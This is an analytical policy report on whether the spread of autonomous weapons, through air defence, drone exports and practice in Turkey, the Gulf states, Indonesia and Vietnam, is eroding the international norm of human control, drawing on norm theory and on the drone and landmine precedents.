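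Regional declarations on autonomous weapons are mainly appeals for negotiations, and they do not stop signatories from buying such weapons. Few of the signatories make these weapons, so they give up little by signing. The declarations are mostly useful in diplomacy, because a small state that cannot send experts to every session in Geneva can rely on a position it has already agreed with its neighbours and ask other governments to respond to it.

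Mali and Niger voted no in committee in 2023 and yes in the plenary thirteen months later. The Freetown meeting of ECOWAS, the West African bloc, is unlikely to explain the change, because both military governments had announced in January 2024 that they were leaving the bloc. Regional texts can also irritate states that were left out. Iran gave as one reason for its abstention in 2023 that the resolution acknowledged an event from which the organisers had deliberately excluded some states.

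A Southeast Asian agreement would be more significant because the region contains buyers, producers and states with active territorial disputes. Proposals for one exist, but ASEAN has not begun negotiations. Its members have an unusually united voting record and a precedent in the 1995 treaty that made Southeast Asia a nuclear-weapon-free zone, although that treaty banned weapons none of them had.

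ASEAN also works by consensus, so one reluctant member could hold up an agreement, as Russia does in Geneva. Singapore has an advanced arms industry and argues that a small state's right to defend itself limits how far any ban can go. Under such an agreement, Vietnam would accept limits on Viettel's products while China, its main concern at sea, accepted none.

An outright ban is therefore unlikely. ASEAN members could more easily agree to ask sellers for the same contract terms, such as test data and a veto over software updates. A seller could refuse Indonesia alone more easily than several ASEAN ministries at once. Vietnam would both make and face these demands, as it is trying to export its own munition.

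## Does the spread of these weapons weaken the norm of human control?

Most governments vote for human control at the United Nations, but each year more of them buy or build weapons that need less of it. Scholars disagree about which matters more to the norm because they disagree about where norms come from.

### Three accounts of how norms change

In 1998 the American political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described norms as having a life cycle. Campaigners persuade a few governments to adopt a new standard, and those governments press others to follow. Once enough have joined, the rest imitate them, partly for approval and partly to avoid standing out. Finnemore and Sikkink called this stage a cascade and found that it rarely began before about a third of all states had adopted the norm. Eventually people take the norm for granted, as they now do the immunity of medics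 in war. They also considered some states critical because a norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. For a norm about a weapon, those are mainly the states that make or use it.

In *How Ideas Spread*, Acharya argues that local officials and thinkers rework foreign ideas to fit what people around them already believe, and criticises research that treats those beliefs as bad habits for good global norms to overcome. This reworking, which Acharya calls localisation, usually produces an adapted version of the norm. Acharya's evidence is that ASEAN members took up cooperative security, which suited their habit of informal consultation, but resisted humanitarian intervention, which clashed with their rule against interfering in one another's affairs.

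Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, argue that scholars studying norms have focused too much on public debate, and that armed forces also create norms by developing, testing and using weapons, whatever their countries' diplomats say in Geneva.

| Account | What should happen as the weapons spread | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
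| Cascade (Finnemore and Sikkink) | Once enough states back human control, including makers, others follow and their forces comply | Almost every state backs the norm, but armed forces ignore it |
| Localisation (Acharya) | Each state endorses a version of human control that suits its own beliefs | States adopt one detailed standard, or reject it outright |
| Practice (Bode and Huelss) | Weapons that need less control become normal, and "control" comes to mean less | Forces acquire the weapons but keep or tighten human control |

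### How practice could lower the standard

Bode and Huelss distinguish two kinds of norm. Fundamental norms concern what is morally right, such as respect for human rights. Procedural norms concern what works inside an organisation, such as efficiency, obedience to orders or defeating the enemy. Scholars usually assume that procedures simply carry out the fundamental norms. Bode and Huelss think the influence also runs the other way, in roughly these steps:

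1. Armed forces develop, test and use a weapon, mostly out of public view and before any law deals with it specifically.
2. When the routine becomes widespread, it turns into a procedural norm, the accepted way of doing the job. It looks technical, so few people dispute it on ethical grounds.
3. The routine then gives the fundamental norm its practical content. Governments still agree that people must control the use of force, but "control" comes to mean whatever the operators of existing weapons do.
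4. Diplomats who later try to write a binding rule find it harder to agree on one, because a working standard already exists.

This standard does not have to be law. Customary law requires widespread and consistent practice, along with a belief that the law requires or permits that practice. The conduct of a few states does not meet this test, but it can still create a status quo that others find hard to challenge.

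Air defence is the best-developed example. Bode (2023), in *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity*, objects that governments debate autonomous weapons as a future problem when weapons in service already use autonomous technology. In the 1960s, crews could not react fast enough to low-flying anti-ship missiles, so designers began to use computers to detect and track them. On the French Crotale system, the software does this work and the operator has a limited time to override it. Each change solved a real problem, and no government announced that it intended to reduce the human role.

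The operator's job shrank but became harder because, according to Bode, long periods with nothing useful to do end in a sudden need to act. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode 2021) describes a study by Bode and Tom Watts that catalogued 28 air defence systems and examined well-known failures. These include the *Vincennes* and Patriot cases, the missile strike that destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014, and Iran's shooting down of a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in January 2020. Bode concludes that armed forces kept a person in the process but came to accept a smaller role for that person as good enough.

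Failures may be over-represented in this evidence. The European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* reports that Bode found people more willing to discuss these systems after a crisis. Ordinary shifts, in which an operator correctly holds fire, leave much less of a record.

American policy gives some support to the third step. The Pentagon's 2012 directive accommodated a weapon already in service by exempting supervised defences such as the Phalanx gun from senior review. But it required review for most other autonomous weapons, so three decades of automatic air defence had not led Washington to treat machine-chosen attacks on vehicles as routine. The officials who wrote the exemption may also have reasonably judged that shooting down a missile raises fewer moral problems than attacking a truck.

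Design choices can also shape practice. *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2023) notes that a target profile typically covers some objects the user does not want to hit, because a broader profile misses fewer real targets. An engineer who broadens the profile so that a munition detects more tanks also makes it more likely to strike a tractor. This is a decision about acceptable harm to civilians, but the engineer may see it as tuning, and a ministry that imports the munition may never learn that anyone made it.

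The theory allows for human control to persist. If armies bought loitering munitions and insisted on approving every strike, that habit would also become a procedural norm. Whether the norm of human control is weakening therefore depends on what forces do, and their practice is much better documented for air defence than for newer drones. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* cites reports that Ukrainian munitions strike without human approval in the final stage of an attack, but in most such strikes a person has already picked the target.

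### Why the norm might survive

Buying autonomous weapons can improve a military's practices, because the buyer may receive courses, manuals and test procedures that its own staff would not have written. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, argue that armed forces want to learn to use AI safely and effectively, as they have with earlier technologies. Commanders have strong reasons to avoid drones that attack their own troops. But an army can test a munition thoroughly, train its crews well and still let the software choose every target. Training protects human control only if it teaches operators when to reject the software's suggestions. Horowitz and Kahn also warn that states are deploying AI with "a patchwork of haphazard policies", if they have any policies at all.

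Public commitment to human control has also widened while the weapons have spread. Bode accepts that the principle is now part of the main international initiatives on military AI, and most states still vote for the yearly UN resolution. If the spread of weapons simply weakened the norm, support for it should be shrinking.

Bode and Huelss's account can also explain this agreement, because it allows states to agree on the term "human control" even as the term comes to require less. What the term requires is therefore a better test of the norm, and the evidence on that is mixed. The Geneva negotiators weakened the safeguards in their text but kept a broad definition.

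Ordinary people still object to machines that kill without a person's approval. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, in January 2026 about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. But the strongest predictor of support across the six uses was a belief that AI in general is beneficial, so opposition could soften as people come to like the AI they use at work or at home, even if their views on war stay the same. The survey did not cover Turkey, the Gulf states, Indonesia or Vietnam, and public opinion constrains defence policy less in most of those countries than in Germany.

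The last argument is that requiring a human pilot may lead to more civilian deaths if software hits the right vehicle more often than a pilot whose video keeps breaking up. Nathan Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that armed forces can permissibly use weapons without live human oversight, and that limits set before launch can preserve both control and clear responsibility. This argument is persuasive for a munition that spends a few minutes searching a small area for one distinctive kind of target. It is much less persuasive for one that searches a populated district for hours, because conditions may change after the commander sets the limits.

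Buyers mostly have to take claims of greater accuracy on trust. If the claims proved true, the norm might weaken because people had found a good reason to change it, rather than because nobody noticed the change.

### Two precedents: armed drones and landmines

The United States first fired a missile from a drone in combat in Afghanistan in 2001. A year later it used a drone to kill suspected militants in Yemen, where it was not openly at war. Armed drones have since spread to dozens of countries, but no treaty on them followed, and a 2016 joint declaration on them produced no results.

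Bode and Huelss use the American drone campaign as their main example of practice setting a norm. They argue that efficiency became a public justification. Officials presented drone strikes as precise and safe for American troops, and in a 2013 poll 75% of American voters approved of them. The campaign also popularised a legal test under which a state may strike militants in another country whose government is "unwilling or unable" to stop them. In July 2015 Turkey told the UN Security Council that Syria was neither able nor willing to stop threats from its territory. Turkey was justifying air strikes in general, but this was a middle power adopting a great power's argument within a year of Washington using it to justify strikes in Syria.

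The drone precedent supports Bode and Huelss on where and against whom states use force, but it is less useful as evidence about human control. Throughout those years, operators normally chose the targets and released the weapons. No treaty specifically required this, but armies had little alternative because the software could not do the job. Their past practice is therefore weak evidence that they will keep a person in charge once software can do it.

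The landmine ban is the more hopeful precedent. By May 1997 about 60 governments, roughly a third of the world's states, supported a ban on anti-personnel mines. Britain and France, both producers, came to support it that year, and about 120 states signed the treaty in December. This is close to what Finnemore and Sikkink's theory predicts, and they used it as an example. The United States, Russia and China did not sign. Margarita Petrova, a political scientist who studied the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, argues that a new norm can take off because great powers oppose it, if campaigners and leading states push hard enough.

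Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus, and they had watched Russia, which never joined the treaty, lay mines on a huge scale in Ukraine. Finnemore and Sikkink's last stage, in which nobody questions the norm any more, can evidently end when a neighbour's conduct makes the banned weapon look necessary. But more than 160 states remain in the treaty, and those that left had to give six months' notice and explain themselves in public, which a state that had never accepted the norm would not have had to do.

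Anti-personnel mines were also easier to ban than autonomous weapons would be. By the 1990s many officers thought their armies could manage without the mines, whereas the war in Ukraine has persuaded armies that they need drones that work under jamming. The landmine ban is therefore an optimistic guide to how far a treaty without the main producers could restrain autonomous weapons.

### What the accounts explain in the five states

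A third of the UN's members is about 65 states, and campaigners count well more than that as open to binding rules, so by numbers alone a norm cascade should already have begun. But most of the states that make these weapons are not among them, so Finnemore and Sikkink's other condition, the support of critical states, remains unmet. Turkey is a critical state by their reasoning, because a standard for armed drones that the most successful exporter rejects would not cover many of the world's air forces.

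| State | What its diplomats do | What it buys or builds | Best-fitting account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | Accept human control in their own reading; abstain on the resolution | Exports drones widely; Baykar advertises automatic strike | Localisation in diplomacy, practice in exports |
| Saudi Arabia | Abstain | Ordered Akincis, whose operators choose targets | None clearly |
| UAE | Moved from abstaining to voting yes in 2024 | Air defences; munitions with "AI targeting" | Cascade for the vote, perhaps practice for air defence |
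| Indonesia | Vote yes | Mostly drones whose operators choose targets | Cascade or localisation |
| Vietnam | Vote yes | State company builds munitions that recognise targets | Practice |

Turkey is the clearest case of localisation. Its delegates accept the principle of human control but argue that existing law already ensures it. This version of the norm suits a government that has faced embargoes and wants no outside limits on its industry. Foreign air forces may learn more from how Turkey's control stations and training courses divide work between operator and software than from its statements.

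Vietnam fits the practice account best. It votes for human control at the General Assembly every year, while a colonel writing in the defence ministry's journal counted less human intervention as a gain in efficiency. These positions match Bode and Huelss's two kinds of norm almost exactly, but one officer's article is weak evidence of the army's norms.

In the UAE, practice could change quickly. Crews who defended the country against Iran's drones may think it normal for software to fire first. The relevance of this air-defence example to the norm depends on whether the habit spreads to weapons that attack people on the ground. Indonesia's steady yes votes fit a norm cascade, but they may only reflect its place in the Non-Aligned Movement. Saudi Arabia has neither embraced the norm nor visibly adopted weapons that would undermine it.

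None of the five is confirmed to have used software to choose targets on the ground, so for these states the practice account depends more on what they design and buy than on how they fight.

### Would published national rules help?

It is unclear whether Turkey, Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Indonesia or Vietnam has published a doctrine, directive or review procedure for autonomous weapons. The three that must review new weapons under treaty do not have to publish how they do so. Turkey's denial over Libya implied that its armed forces have some internal rule on who orders an attack.

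An unpublished rule can restrain a country's own soldiers, but it cannot create a shared expectation among states, because other governments do not know what it requires. The American directive, by contrast, has been public since 2012. Foreign officials can quote it, copy it or accuse Washington of breaking it, and its definition of an autonomous weapon closely resembles those that the ICRC and the Geneva group use.

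If none of the five has published a policy on human control, suppliers' default settings and training manuals will have more influence over how crews behave, and outsiders will have no national standard against which to judge a particular strike. A government under attack will also find it easier to switch on an autonomous mode, because doing so would break no public promise.

Bode recommends that governments specify what the people in the process are for, since different purposes need different arrangements. A doctrine that does this would be more useful than one that only promises "appropriate" control. A person who is there to correct the software's mistakes needs time and independent information, while one who serves as an emergency stop needs a reliable link to the weapon. If the purpose is accountability, the armed forces need records of who decided what. One operator with ten seconds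 and one screen probably cannot do all three jobs.

Defence ministries can fairly object to publishing such details, because an enemy who learns that operators must approve every shot will know to disarm the weapon by jamming the link. That is a good reason to keep settings secret, but a weaker one for hiding which office reviews a weapon, which tests it must pass or who can authorise an autonomous mode.

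Other middle powers have done more of this work in public, chiefly through the REAIM summits, and Horowitz and Kahn want them to lead that process whether or not the United States and China take part. Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, proposes that they write a code of conduct and preserve it until military powers see its value.

Both proposals depend mainly on states that already support human control, and even those states can depart from the principle in practice. South Korea's SGR-A1, a sentry gun used on the border with North Korea, could in theory detect, select and fire at a person without human intervention, though Bode and Huelss could not establish how easily its crews could switch it to that mode.

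### Do smaller wars loosen limits on great powers?

Kempkey and colleagues (2026) argue that smaller wars set precedents in areas where rules are weak or absent. If armies use autonomous weapons in a regional war and nobody enforces a limit, the practice starts to look normal, and great powers feel less bound by their own limits. They say the same applies to AI-generated disinformation and to passing AI-enabled weapons to armed groups. They expect these precedents to make it easier for great powers to join proxy wars and to increase the risk of crises between those powers.

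They judge it somewhat likely that smaller wars will make relations between great powers less stable in the near term. That estimate covers weakened norms together with disinformation and countries changing patrons, with no separate figure for norms. It gives the direction of change but not its size. They also acknowledge that norms sometimes prove resilient.

Their category of "non-great-power conflict" makes the argument harder to test because it includes wars between a great power and a smaller state, such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine. When Russian software picks a target in Zaporizhzhia, a great power is setting the precedent itself. One of the studies they cite on the decay of norms concerns American revision of the ban on torture, where a great power also weakened a norm directly.

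In both precedents above, influence also ran mainly from great powers to smaller ones. Turkey borrowed an American legal argument, and Russia's mines led its neighbours to leave the landmine treaty. Hiebert's account of recent American policy gives little sign that smaller wars caused it. Hiebert describes a January 2026 Pentagon memo that orders officials to remove bureaucratic barriers to military AI, and a national strategy that promises American dominance in autonomous weapons. Rivalry with China explains both at least as well as events in Libya or Karabakh do.

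Exports offer the closest support for the argument that the spread of these weapons weakens the norm. When the United States relaxed its interpretation of the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2025, an official cited competition from Turkey and China as a reason, so a middle power's conduct did help to loosen a limit on a great power. But that conduct was selling weapons, not using them in combat, and the United States had been seeking the change since 2017, before Turkey exported many armed drones.

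To confirm the argument, researchers would need to find a great power relaxing a written limit after a smaller state had done the same in war, and its officials or lawyers citing that example. They could look in revisions of the American directive and in statements at the Geneva talks in 2027 and 2028. Muted reactions would also be evidence, for instance if governments that usually object said nothing after a smaller state killed civilians in a strike on a target chosen by a machine.

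The argument that the spread of these weapons weakens the norm would look wrong if great powers kept loosening their limits first, or if smaller states that broke the norm met protest and stopped. Libya partly fits the second case. Reports about the Kargu-2 drone there caused an outcry, its maker stopped advertising an autonomous mode, and the Pentagon's 2023 revision of its directive kept the requirement for human judgement. Such tests depend on knowing that software chose the target, which outsiders can rarely show.
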